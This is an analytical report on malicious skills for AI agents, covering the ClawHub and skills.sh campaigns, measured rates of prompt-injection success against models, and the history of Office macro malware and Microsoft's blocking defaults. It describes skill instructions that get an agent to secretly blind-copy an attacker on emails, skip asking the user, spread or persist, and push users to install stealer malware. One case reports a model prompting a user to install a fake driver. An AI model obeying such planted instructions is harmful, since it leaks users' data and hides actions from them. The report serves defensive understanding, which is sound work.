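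Claude Opus 5, released in July, had an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a more general benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's August figures for the three GPT-5.6 models range from 2.94% to 3.77% for instructions hidden in content such as emails, web pages and code repositories.

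Given these results, current models probably also refuse more of the blatantly harmful instructions in skills. The results are much weaker evidence about ambiguous instructions, because a model can't distrust every instruction in a skill as it can in a web page.

Older results also differ widely between the two kinds of test. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that ordinary injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Its successor, Opus 4.7, carried out 27.4% of the first-session attacks in SKILLHARM, also in a coding agent. The attacks and tasks differed, so the comparison is loose. The success of ordinary injections also depended heavily on the setting. When Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

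GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 faced the same SKILLHARM attacks in the same agent, which is the closest to a like-for-like comparison of models on skills. The attack success rate was about five percentage points lower for GPT-5.5. Later models may have improved faster, but a company choosing one would need to see its results on poisoned skills and how often it still follows legitimate ones.

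## How have attackers used skill registries?

The obedience tests start with a harmful skill already installed. Attackers have been placing such skills in public registries since late 2025, and security companies have found hundreds at a time. In the best-documented cases, the skill was a lure for an ordinary password-stealing program. Other malicious skills need no such program because they direct the agent to do the harm with its own tools, and these are harder to count.

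### The ClawHub campaign

OpenClaw, first named Clawdbot and then Moltbot, went viral in early 2026. It runs on the user's own computer, and people connect it to their email, calendars and messages. Most users find skills for it on ClawHub, according to VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026). (VirusTotal is a Google service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines.)

Attackers uploaded at least 14 malicious skills between 27 and 29 January, according to the timeline in Secure Blink's *Open Claw marketplace flooded with 341 malicious skills*. By 1 February there were more than 230 across ClawHub and the code-hosting site GitHub. Attackers disguised them as tools people were looking for. *ClawHavoc 341 malicious ClawedBot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), an audit by the security company Koi, has the fullest list, including 111 cryptocurrency tools,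 57 YouTube utilities and 28 skills advertised as keeping other software up to date. Another 29 had names close to ClawHub's own, to catch people who mistyped it.

The documentation looked professional, but under "Prerequisites" it listed another program that the skill supposedly needed. Windows users were told to download an archive from GitHub, unlock it with a supplied password and run the program inside. The password was meant to stop antivirus tools from scanning the archive. Mac users were told to copy a command from a text-sharing site and paste it into the Terminal. The command downloaded a script, which then downloaded the malware. CyberInsider's *341 OpenClaw skills distribute macOS malware via ClickFix instructions* classes this as ClickFix, an existing trick in which attackers persuade people to run a harmful command themselves.

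The Mac program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program recorded keystrokes.

The security company Trend Micro analysed 39 skills that listed a fake driver as a prerequisite and used it to deliver the Atomic Stealer malware. GPT-4o prompted the user to install the driver, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 flagged it, according to VPN Central's *Malicious OpenClaw Skills Deploy Atomic macOS Stealer Through Fake Driver Prompts*.

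Antivirus software was little help at the point of installation. VirusTotal examined one of the skills, a supposed Yahoo Finance tool, and none of its engines flagged the package, which contained almost no code. When the analysts followed the skill's instructions and submitted the Mac program they led to, 16 engines detected it. The skill came from an account called hightower6eu. VirusTotal had analysed 314 of that account's skills by 2 February, and all were malicious.

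Koi researcher Oren Yomtov audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw agent, and checked every finding. Koi counted 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Three of the other six used a similar false prerequisite. Two were working search tools for a betting site, with a backdoor about 180 lines into the code. The last, a weather tool, sent the agent's configuration file to an outside address.

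OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, responded within a day or so by letting users report skills. OpenClaw then arranged for VirusTotal to scan the skills on ClawHub, and skills.sh added scanners from three other companies, according to *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits. ClawHub now also publishes its own verdict on each skill version, which Koc and colleagues call the ClawScan verdict.

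Attackers soon got around the first scans by putting the harmful content on outside websites. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* describes 37 such skills from one account. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, praised the speed of OpenClaw's response but concluded that the registry couldn't do much about content it didn't host.

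### Why the published counts differ

Koi found 341 malicious skills among those ClawHub listed at the start of February, about 12% of the registry. By 16 February, Koi had found 824, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to about 8%.

A later count of 1,184 malicious skills covers ClawHub's full upload history, including skills no longer on the site, so dividing it by the number of skills on ClawHub on any one day would overstate how much of the registry was malicious. The count probably comes from *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy. Antiy's definition of a trojan is also broad, covering skills that contain only phishing text with web links and no malicious code in the traditional sense.

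Other counts use different definitions of malicious. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* reports malicious behaviour in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first week of February. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh, or about 2%. Snyk also found at least one critical security problem in 13.4% of the skills, but such problems can result from carelessness. At least eight of the confirmed malicious skills were still available on ClawHub when Snyk published. In November, the security company Acronis counted over 575 OpenClaw skills that delivered malware to Windows and macOS (Pogorelec, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, 2026).

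The share of malicious skills is much lower in broader collections. The antivirus company ESET analysed nearly 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and found thousands that were malicious, according to its summary, reposted by Brownie2019 as *ESET tracks rise in malicious AI skills and adaptable malware*. That is probably around 1% or less. ESET classed tens of thousands more as suspicious.

Most installs on skills.sh go to a few hundred skills, so most people's risk depends far more on whether an attacker gets into that group than on how many malicious skills sit unused elsewhere in the registry. None of these percentages is therefore the chance that a user's next skill will be malicious.

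### Theft by code and manipulation by text

Liu and colleagues have done the most careful study of what malicious skills do. They started with the 98,380 skills they had collected from skillsmp.com and skills.rest, and first inspected the files without running them, which is called static analysis. They used software to search for 14 warning signs, such as a command to download and run a script, and used GPT-5.2 to check the prose for hidden or manipulative instructions. This step flagged 4,287 skills.

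The team then ran each flagged skill several times, with a 60-second limit, in an isolated container holding fake passwords and keys. Of these skills, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending a fake key to an outside server. Two researchers reviewed them independently and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. Most of the other 605 were harmless tools that need sensitive access, such as password managers and security-testing programs. A registry that blocked everything suspicious at this stage would have removed more harmless skills than malicious ones.

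The true number is higher than 157, but it is unclear by how much. The researchers rechecked a sample of 413 skills that static analysis had flagged but they had not confirmed as malicious, and found that 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within the 60 seconds. The paper's appendix labels these dormant malware, which would imply about 3,850 more malicious skills. That is hard to reconcile with the description of most of the 605 as benign. Ordinary software also waits for certain dates or checks which machine it is on.

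One publisher accounted for 85 of the 157 (54.1%). Each of its skills impersonated a different brand, in sectors from finance to healthcare, and all shared the same 26 lines of text. The shared text included the reassurance "Your credentials, your choice", but the skills also downloaded and ran a script from the attacker's server. A registry could find a campaign like this with fairly little effort by comparing new skills with one another.

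Liu and colleagues distinguish two main types of attack. In theft by code (110 skills), the attacker gets an external script to run on the user's computer, usually to collect passwords and keys. In manipulation by text (16 skills), the written instructions override the user's wishes or the agent's safety rules. Eight skills combined the two types, and 23 fit neither.

The clearest example of manipulation by text is an email skill whose instructions told the agent to blind-copy the attacker without asking or telling the user. The agent sends the email with its normal email tool, so antivirus software has no harmful program to find. Another skill, for the messaging service Slack, told the agent not to use its tool for asking the user questions. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says a malicious skill can also act through accounts that the agent is already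 logged into, so the attacker doesn't need to exploit a software flaw.

Attackers can also use a skill's text to do more than leak data. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes skills whose instructions get agents to spread the skills further, and others that change what an agent does the next time it starts.

The balance between the two types in this study depends heavily on the one large publisher. Without its 85 skills, there would be roughly 25 to 35 thefts by code and about 15 manipulations by text. Some of the remaining skills may not be the work of criminals either. One is a near-copy of a legitimate PowerPoint skill, with three added lines that have the agent run a "backup" script and upload the user's files. Schmotz and colleagues had published almost the same attack as a demonstration a few months earlier, so the skill may be a copy of their experiment.

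### Cloned skills and install counts

In a later campaign on skills.sh, attackers copied existing skills under similar names and left the copies harmless until they had built up installs, according to research by the security company Zenity, reported in August 2026 in TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. The attackers then added instructions for the agent to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and send them out, along with details of the machine. A reviewer who checked one of these skills on the day it appeared would have seen only the harmless version.

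Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that it believes the attackers were holding for later use. Vercel and Microsoft removed the malicious skills that Zenity reported. Copies already on users' computers stay there until the users delete them.

The skills in one family had more than 1.7 million installs combined, but that total doesn't show how many people were harmed. TechRadar notes that it isn't a count of unique users, and one person or automated system can install the same skill many times. Some installs came before the attackers had added anything harmful. Attackers also have a reason to inflate the total, since a popular skill looks safer, and they could do so with a simple program that repeats the install command. Zenity could not say how many people had lost data.

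The ClawHub figures need the same caution. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills target OpenClaw users* reports that skills from the hightower6eu account had almost 7,000 downloads and ranked among the most downloaded on the site. It also counts 353 links to malware in those skills, or about 20 downloads per link. Koi and VirusTotal were analysing thousands of ClawHub skills at about that time, so researchers probably account for some of the downloads. A downloaded skill also did no damage until the user or their agent installed the false prerequisite.

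Even a sound estimate of how many agents loaded a skill would not show how much harm it did. For example, a fake skill that the security company AIR made as a harmless test reached 26,000 agents, according to the company (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

### How much of this is ordinary malware?

Existing defences such as antivirus software can stop many attacks that end with an ordinary malicious program, but they have nothing to detect in attacks that consist only of instructions. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reports that the service analysed 35,878 skills submitted by people and organisations and classed 6,637 as malicious. Of the malicious skills, 62% contained no malicious code, only plain-language instructions. These figures, from October 2026, seem at first to show that most attacks consist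 only of instructions.

But "download this program and run it" is also a plain-language instruction. Most of the ClawHavoc skills would fit VirusTotal's description, even though they delivered Atomic Stealer or a Windows trojan. The 62% is therefore an upper limit on attacks that use instructions alone. Liu and colleagues similarly found 84.2% of the harmful passages in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in scripts, yet three-quarters of the malicious skills downloaded and ran outside code.

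It is more useful to sort the attacks by whether a program from the attacker was involved at any stage:

| Collection | Malicious skills | Attacker's program involved | Possibly instructions alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClawHub, February 2026 | 341 | 341 (100%) | 0 |
| skillsmp.com and skills.rest, January 2026 | 157 | At least 118 (75%) | At most 39 (25%) |
| Skills submitted to VirusTotal, October 2026 | 6,637 | At least 38% | At most 62% |

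In the first row, three of the 341 skills had the harmful program in the package. The other 338 sent the user or agent elsewhere for it. In the second row, the attacks counted as involving a program are the 110 thefts by code and the eight combined attacks. Some of the remaining 39 also involved a program, including the PowerPoint skill with its upload script.

The upper limit for instructions alone rises over the year, which might mean attackers are relying more on the agent itself. The Zenity campaign is consistent with this, since the added instructions had the agent collect and send the data. About 30% of the dangerous skills Zenity identified used Claude Code or OpenClaw to install malware. But the collections differ too much to establish a trend. Each of the first two is dominated by a single campaign, and the third depends on which skills people chose to submit.

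Attackers still use skills to spread ordinary malware. On 26 November 2026, AIR reported that an attacker had been publishing fake "improved" versions of popular coding skills since July, bundled with a program that installs a Windows trojan called MopsStealer. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) says that 487 public repositories still held the files that day, 413 of them forks (copies of someone else's repository). One of the skills was still on skills.sh, marked as having passed three security audits.

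At least three-quarters of the malicious skills collected in early 2026 depended on a harmful program running on the user's computer, where antivirus software or a rule against unknown programs might have stopped it. For the ClawHub skills, the program nearly always came from another site after installation, so a ban on bundled scripts would have stopped at most three of the 341. None of these measures would stop the email skill, because its only harmful act is to send an ordinary email with one extra recipient. Stopping it requires a check on where the agent sends the user's mail.

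## What happened when office documents could carry programs?

In the mid-1990s, Microsoft Word users had a problem much like the one skills now pose. Some of the files they exchanged looked like ordinary documents but contained programs that Word would run. Microsoft tried several controls over the next two decades, and attackers' responses to them are some of the best evidence on which controls work.

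### Concept and the shared template

A macro is a small program in a document that automates a routine job, such as filling in a standard letter. According to Check Point Research's *The death of please enable macros and what it means*, people commonly believed until the mid-1990s that a computer caught a virus only when someone ran a program on it. In 1994 the researcher Joel McNamara wrote a macro virus to show that opening a document could also infect a computer, but he kept it secret. In 1995 an unknown author released a similar virus, Concept, which spread around the world.

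Gordon's *What a (Winword.)Concept* explains how the Concept virus spread. Whenever Word opened a document, it ran any macro named AutoOpen without asking or telling the user. Concept's AutoOpen macro checked whether the virus was already on the computer. If not, it copied the virus into NORMAL.DOT, the shared template on which Word based new documents. One of the copied macros was named FileSaveAs, so it ran in place of Word's own "Save As" command. From then on, every document the user saved with that command carried the virus to its next reader.

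Word let any macro permanently change how the program worked, and the Concept virus needed only that ability. A skill that edits AGENTS.md persists in much the same way.

Concept did little damage. Its PayLoad macro contained only the remark "That's enough to prove my point", although Gordon warned that anyone could easily make it do something worse. Even software companies passed the virus on. Virus Bulletin, a trade journal, reported that a British firm sent a CD-ROM with infected documents to more than 5,500 Windows NT users in September 1995. Microsoft accidentally did the same to a number of software companies, according to The Independent. By July 1996, Concept was the most commonly reported virus of any kind, with 14.2% of the incidents in Virus Bulletin's table for that month.

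Microsoft's first protective tool detected only the Concept virus. CIAC, the US Department of Energy's computer security team, soon warned that the tool missed newer macro viruses, including one that deleted files from the hard drive.

### The Office 97 warning and Melissa

Microsoft then tried a warning that covered all macros, first in Word 7.0a and then, in a fuller version, in Word 97. *Throwback Thursday* (Muttik, 1999) describes the Word 97 version. When someone opened a document containing macros, Word showed a dialog box warning that some macros "may contain viruses that could harm your computer". The user could disable the macros, which was the default, enable them or not open the document. But users could turn the warning off permanently.

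The warning sometimes appeared for documents that no longer had any macros, because deleting a macro left traces in the file, as Microsoft's *WD97* (1998) acknowledges. It could also fail to appear when it was needed. Microsoft had to release a patch because Word 97 gave no warning if the macros were in a template that the document linked to. Even a correct warning showed only that macros were present, so an accountant who relied on a colleague's macros saw the same message as someone opening a virus.

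Macro viruses multiplied in the meantime. The test collection at the University of Hamburg's Virus Test Center held 617 in July 1997 and 2,875 in March 1999.

Melissa appeared on 26 March 1999 as a Word document attached to an email, usually from someone the recipient knew. The subject line was "Important Message From" followed by the sender's name. According to CERT (1999), a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, if the macros ran, Melissa lowered Word's security setting so that the user would get no more warnings. It then emailed itself to the first 50 entries in every Outlook address book it could read, and infected Word's shared template.

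Three days later, Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers, according to CERT's follow-up in May. One site received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes. CERT explained that people had to open the attachment and permit macros to run, so many of those affected had presumably clicked through Word's macro warning or turned it off earlier. Melissa did not exploit any new flaw in Word.

### Silent blocking in Office 2000

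Office 2000 introduced three security levels. At Low, every macro ran. At Medium, the user chose whether to run macros, much as in Word 97. At High, Office disabled any macro without a digital signature and did not tell the user. If a macro had a valid signature from an unfamiliar publisher, the user could run it only by choosing to trust that publisher from then on.

Microsoft (1999) explained the lack of a warning in a white paper on the new settings, saying that users might carelessly dismiss one by clicking "Enable Macros". The company also warned that Office had very little defence against malicious code once a user had let it run. Such code could lower the security level, as Melissa did, or add its author to the list of trusted publishers. Administrators could prevent users and viruses from changing these settings on Windows NT and Windows 2000, but not on Windows 95 or 98.

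Sources disagree about which Office programs were set to High by default. Bontchev (2006), in *The real reason for the decline of the macro virus*, says that silent blocking was off by default in Office 2000 and on in later versions. Microsoft's white paper says that Word 2000 was set to High by default because Word had the most macro viruses. That suggests Excel and PowerPoint started at a lower level. If so, Bontchev was right about those two programs but wrong about Word. The University of Houston's *How do I disable Macros in Microsoft Office?*, which covers a later version of Office, gives High as the default in every application.

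### Why macro viruses declined

Macro viruses were at their height when Office 2000 came out. They made up about two-thirds of the reports for December 1999 in Virus Bulletin's *Virus Prevalence* (1999). Infections of all kinds were also rising fast, from 10 a month per 1,000 PCs in early 1996 to 32 in early 1998 and 91 in early 2000 (Stanford University, 2000).

Bontchev dates the peak of macro viruses to April 2000. Szappanos (*VBA is not dead!*, 2014) describes a slow decline after 2001 and calls macro malware "practically extinct" in the five years or so before 2014. By 2005 the three most reported threats were the email worms Zafi-D, Netsky-P and Sober-Z, which together made up 38% of reports to the antivirus company Sophos (Pinsent Masons, *Malware threats up 48% in 2005, says Sophos*).

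Bontchev, an antivirus researcher, was replying to Peter Cooper of Sophos, who had offered three explanations. Cooper thought that users had become more careful, that virus writers had grown frustrated with the limits of the macro language, and that mail servers were blocking Office attachments from unknown senders. Bontchev rejected all three:

- Users were still double-clicking on programs attached to emails, and it would be odd if they had learned caution only about documents.
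- The macro language was powerful enough for a sophisticated virus, and a macro could install an ordinary program to do anything else.
- Bontchev had never come across a mail server that blocked Office attachments from unknown senders, and thought users would have been furious if one did.

Bontchev credited silent blocking. If Office had asked, he argued, most users would have clicked "OK" without thinking, but they weren't tempted to run a macro they didn't know was there. The block also inconvenienced them little. People often exchanged documents but rarely exchanged macros, and those who used macros had mostly written them or bought them from a legitimate company. He thought it a pity that the same policy couldn't work for ordinary programs, because people still downloaded those from dubious sources and sent them to each other. Skills look more like ordinary programs in this respect, because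 people install a stranger's skill for what is in it.

A change in the macro language helped nearly eliminate some individual viruses. Office 97 replaced Word's old macro language with a new one, and Word 97 automatically translated old macros when it opened them. Muttik reports that Microsoft designed the translator not to convert a few of the most common viruses, including Concept. Concept's share of reports fell from 14.2% in July 1996 to 0.03% in Virus Bulletin's *Virus Prevalence* (2000). But macro viruses as a group were still near their peak in 2000 because virus writers had created new ones in the new language.

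Antivirus software probably also helped reduce macro viruses, especially older ones that every scanner could detect. But it is a weak explanation for the overall decline, because scanners were already in use when macro viruses were spreading fastest, and they also checked for the email worms that were spreading widely in 2005.

The best alternative to Bontchev's explanation is that attackers switched to other kinds of malware. Email worms could spread much faster than a virus that depended on people sharing documents, and by 2005 Sophos was attributing much new malware to criminal gangs looking for profit. But the Melissa macro virus had already emailed itself, so the switch to other kinds of worm still needs explaining. Silent blocking may have been one reason. The surge in worms would also have reduced macro viruses' share of reports even if the number of macro virus reports had stayed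 the same.

Silent blocking seems to me the best-supported single cause, partly because of what happened after Microsoft weakened it. But nobody appears to have compared infection rates between similar users with and without the High setting, so the size of its effect is unknown.

### The return of macro malware

Office 2007 disabled all macros by default but showed a notice that let users turn them on. In *Microsoft Office Macro Warnings* (2021), Gutfleisch, Peiffer and colleagues consider this a step back from Office 2000 because users could again easily enable a malicious macro by accident.

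Attackers were slow to take advantage. Hofman (2008), in *Blast from the future?*, reported a few malicious Word documents in September 2008, mostly in Europe. Macro malware did not return in force until 2014. This delay suggests that the default does not explain everything. Part of the delay may be due to companies taking years to upgrade Office. Check Point Research suggests another reason, describing malicious macros as a technique that attackers had forgotten and had to rediscover.

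The new macros downloaded and ran a malicious program instead of copying themselves into other documents. They relied on the document's text to persuade readers to enable them. One document that Szappanos examined showed a blurred transaction report, with instructions to enable macros to see it clearly and an arrow pointing to the place to click. Others claimed that the content was confidential. A few gave no reason at all and seem to have relied on curiosity.

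Szappanos counted at least 75 variants between the end of January and the middle of 2014. In March and April, macro downloaders were the third most common kind of malicious document reported to his laboratory at Sophos, behind documents that exploited two known flaws in Office. By November, criminals were using macros to spread the banking trojan Dridex and the ransomware TorrentLocker.

Grooten (2014), in *Macro malware on the rise again*, was reluctant to blame the users. He pointed out that software often disabled advanced features for security reasons, and people sometimes had to enable them just to print a downloaded document. Some attackers used the security warning to deceive people. Zeltser describes documents that presented the warning as a sign that someone had secured the contents, so that clicking "Enable Content" seemed like the way to unlock them.

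The ClawHub skills with false "Prerequisites" worked in much the same way. In both cases, the attacker wrote a plausible reason for the user to take the one step the software would not take by itself.

### The 2016 policy for administrators

Office 2010 had added another barrier, Protected View, which opens risky documents in a sandbox where people can read them but macros can't run. Readers could leave it with a click, and attackers put instructions to do so in their documents.

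In March 2016, Microsoft gave companies a way to stop users from running macros in files from the internet, including email attachments from outside the company. Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* describes a setting that administrators could apply to Word, Excel and PowerPoint across an organisation. Users still saw a notice, but it had no button for running the macro. Anyone with a legitimate need had to ask the administrator to find another way, such as moving the file to a location that the company trusted.

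Office decided which files to block by checking for the mark-of-the-web, a label that Windows attaches to files from the internet. Macros in a company's internal files could therefore keep working. This was more practical than the approach in Office 2000, which required the company to sign its macros, but it depended on the label being present and correct.

Microsoft reported at the time that 98% of the threats aimed at Office used macros. That figure counted detections by a service that protected business customers, and a detection is not necessarily a successful infection. Customers evidently wanted the new setting, because the most common request Microsoft received was to add it to Office 2013, which it did in September 2016 (Microsoft, 2016).

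The policy protected only organisations whose administrators turned it on. Everyone else still saw the notice with the button until 2022, when Microsoft began to block macros in files from the internet by default.

### What one click is worth

The sequence of controls lines up fairly well with the amount of macro malware:

| Setting | Unsigned macro in a document from outside | What the user had to do to run it | Macro malware at the time |
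| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word 6, 1995 | Ran on opening | Nothing | Concept became the most reported virus |
| Word 97 | Warning dialog | Click once | Still growing; about two-thirds of virus reports by late 1999 |
| Word 2000 at High | Disabled silently | Change the security level | Peaked in 2000, then declined |
| Office 2007 and later | Disabled with a notice | Click on the notice | Returned in force from 2014 |
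| Office 2016 with the administrators' policy | Blocked with a notice | Ask the administrator | No separate figures |

Other things changed over these years, including attackers' motives and the other software on people's computers. But both controls that users could dismiss with a click coincided with widespread macro malware.

Gutfleisch and colleagues tested whether people would enable macros in email attachments. They asked 36 people to play a personal assistant and work through 14 emails, supposedly to measure the speed of an Outlook plugin. Some attachments contained macros, but none of the tasks required running them. The participants had read that their imaginary company had recently suffered a security breach, so they had some reason to be careful. Even so, 23 of them (64%) enabled at least one macro, and 17 (47%) enabled one from a phishing email.

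Of the 36 participants, 31 said they had seen both the Protected View notice and the macro notice, and 33 had come across macro warnings before the study. But 26 saw no risk in the message or didn't understand it, and 11 admitted clicking instinctively or out of habit. Both notices were yellow bars with a button, and some participants couldn't tell the difference between "Enable Editing" and "Enable Content". People who rated their computer skills highly did not do significantly better.

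The researchers recruited a small, young, well-educated sample through people they knew. Participants used someone else's computer, which may have made them less careful than they would be with their own. The percentages are therefore not a reliable estimate of how often office workers click through the warning, but the study shows that people can notice a warning they have seen many times and still run the macro.

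A better warning would probably stop more people. Gutfleisch and colleagues cite a laboratory study of phishing websites in which 79% of participants heeded a warning that interrupted them, compared with 13% for one they could ignore. They recommend redesigning the macro notice, but they also think that IT departments, in companies that have them, should vet macros so that users don't have to.

Agents' permission prompts have the same weakness as the macro notice, although they may still stop some attacks, just as the notice protected the participants who ignored it. A company that needs to reliably stop a particular action should have an administrator block it, without giving users a button to override the block.

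## What did blocking internet macros by default do to attackers?

In 2022 Microsoft extended its block on internet macros to everyone who used Office on Windows. Within about a year, malicious macros had almost disappeared from email. The evidence for this default is better than for Office's earlier macro settings, because several security companies were counting attacks before and after the change. But attackers kept finding other ways to get people to run their programs, and it is much less clear that fewer people were harmed.

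### How a file gets the mark-of-the-web

The block relies on the mark-of-the-web, which began as a feature of Internet Explorer. Wixey explains in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images*, an analysis for Sophos, that the browser added a comment to each saved web page to record where the page came from. The saved copy then got no more access to the computer than the live site had. Microsoft later extended the mark to other downloads and to email attachments.

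The process starts when a browser or email program saves a file. Windows sorts sources into five zones: the computer itself, the company network, trusted sites, the internet and restricted sites. By default, files from the internet and restricted zones get the mark. Microsoft's documentation describes Windows as adding it, but whether a file gets the mark depends largely on the program that saves it. Some programs don't support the mark. In others, according to Wixey, the result can depend on whether the user picks "Save As" or drags the file into a folder.

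Windows stores the mark in an alternate data stream, which is a second set of data attached to the same file. The stream is called Zone.Identifier and contains a few lines of text:

```
[ZoneTransfer]
ZoneId=3
ReferrerUrl=(the page that linked to the file)
HostUrl=(the address the file came from)
```

The number 3 stands for the internet. Only drives that use NTFS, the usual Windows file system, can hold this stream, so a copy saved to a USB stick in the older FAT32 format loses the mark.

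Office reads the zone number when someone opens a document that contains macros. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* lists the checks that follow, in this order for the subscription version:

1. If the file is in a folder that the user or company has designated as a trusted location, Office runs the macros.
2. If the macros have a valid signature from a publisher that the computer already trusts, Office runs them.
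3. If an administrator has set a policy, Office follows it.
4. If the user clicked "Enable Content" for this same file before the change, Office runs the macros.
5. Otherwise, Office blocks them.

Before 2022, the last step usually led to the yellow notice with an "Enable Content" button. Users now see a "Security Risk" banner whose only button is "Learn More". To override the block, they have to find the file in Windows, open its Properties window and tick "Unblock", which removes the mark. The "Learn More" page explains how to do this. An attacker can put the same instructions in an email, but the victim has to follow more steps than before.

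Some files from outside don't get the mark. According to Microsoft's documentation, these include files downloaded by the OneDrive sync program and files that users open from SharePoint with "Open in Desktop App". The default also doesn't apply to Office on Macs, phones or the web.

### The rollout and the July pause

In October 2021, Microsoft announced that it would disable Excel 4.0 macros by default. These use an older language found only in Excel. In February 2022, it announced the block on VBA macros, which use the language that Office programs have shared since the late 1990s. Users of a preview version began getting the block on 12 April.

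In early July, Microsoft withdrew the default block without telling customers. Wolfe (2022), in *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros*, credits another user with spotting the reversal, which a Microsoft official then confirmed in the comments under a company blog post. Microsoft later added a notice to the post, attributing the pause to "user feedback" and promising to make the change easier to use.

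The company didn't say what the feedback was, but comments under the post give some idea. One person's business produced Excel reports for clients, who complained about the block every day. Another person tested attachments sent between colleagues and found that only some recipients' copies got the mark, even though everyone was on the same email system.

Security experts were unhappy about the pause, according to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022). Office Watch's *Microsoft reverses Office macro blocks without telling customers* (2022) notes that Microsoft announced the end of the brief pause on 20 July, and the block started reaching ordinary subscribers on 27 July. The main published change was clearer documentation, especially for files on SharePoint and network drives. Companies on slower update schedules got the block on 11 October 2022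 or 10 January 2023.

### Proofpoint's figures

The most quoted numbers come from *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), by Proofpoint, a company that filters email for businesses. Between October 2021 and June 2022, attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66%, while they made much more use of Windows shortcut files and container files, which hold other files. A shortcut file normally opens a program when someone double-clicks it, but it can also hold a command that downloads malware.

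Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* (2022) gives the approximate counts behind the percentages:

| Email campaigns using | October 2021 | June 2022 | Proofpoint's percentage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VBA macros | Just under 70 | About 21 | Down about 66%, including Excel 4.0 macros |
| Container or shortcut files | About 70 | Close to 200 | Up nearly 175% |
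| Shortcut files alone | Fewer than 10 | Just over 70 | Up 1,675% |

The last percentage is so large because the starting number was tiny. A rise from 4 campaigns to 71 would be exactly 1,675%. The fall in macros started from a much larger number. Proofpoint saw almost 700 VBA campaigns in 2021, according to Cybersecurity Dive, or about 58 a month. October was therefore a fairly busy month, but June 2022 was still about 64% below the 2021 monthly average.

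The counts also don't show that attacks fell overall. VBA campaigns dropped by about 50 a month, while container and shortcut campaigns rose by about 130. Excel 4.0 campaigns had been nearly as common as VBA ones in 2021, so if they fell steeply too, the total may have stayed roughly level. Some campaigns could appear in two rows, because attackers sometimes put a document with macros inside a container.

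Proofpoint counted campaigns, which its *The Human Factor Report* defines as a series of common actions by one attacker in pursuit of a goal, so an attacker who emails a hundred people counts the same as one who emails a million. Proofpoint included only campaigns that its researchers had analysed by hand, so the counts partly reflect what they chose to look at. A single busy group could also move the numbers. Use of Excel 4.0 macros spiked in March 2022, probably because of the gang behind the Emotet malware, and fell back when the gang's activity dropped in April.

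The period ended in June, before the block had reached most users, so most of the fall can't have come from Office blocking VBA macros on victims' computers. (Excel 4.0 macros are a partial exception, because Microsoft had disabled them by default in its subscription version by February.) Proofpoint's Sherrod DeGrippo told Computer Weekly that attackers had started working on ways round the block as soon as Microsoft announced it, and that the July pause had no notable effect on them. If that is right, the announcement itself led attackers to switch methods, presumably because they could see that their main one would soon stop working.

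### Evidence from other companies

Sophos instead counted the malicious files that its software detected on customers' systems. Wixey found that between April and September 2022, detections of common Word and Excel formats fell, while detections of disk images rose, peaking in July. Detections of common archive formats such as ZIP and RAR hardly changed, apart from a spike in early September. Detections of rarer archive formats rose until mid-June and then followed no clear trend.

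This supports Proofpoint's finding that attackers' use of Office files declined, but only partly supports its account of what replaced them. When asked whether archives were filling the gap left by macros, Wixey answered, "Hard to say." The Sophos data have their own weakness, because a malicious Word file may exploit a software flaw instead of using macros.

Trend Micro's *Email Threat Landscape Report* also reports that attackers switched to other methods because of Microsoft's decision to block internet macros by default. It describes documents with macros as attackers' most popular way in for seven years.

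The decline continued after the block took effect. Proofpoint's 2023 follow-up covers January 2021 to March 2023, and CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* (2023) quotes it as finding that macros had "barely made an appearance" so far that year. This result is much stronger than the 66% and dates from after Microsoft finished the main rollout. The evidence is still limited to one company's view of email, and Proofpoint sells protection against the attacks it counts.

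### Disk images and shortcuts

Attackers first responded by getting rid of the mark, which they could do by putting a document in a disk image. A disk image is a single file that contains a copy of a whole disk, and Windows can open it like a plugged-in drive. Windows marks a downloaded disk image in the ISO format, but the files inside sit on the image's own file system, which can't hold an NTFS stream. In 2022 Windows treated those files as unmarked, so a document opened from the image showed the old notice, with the button for enabling macros.

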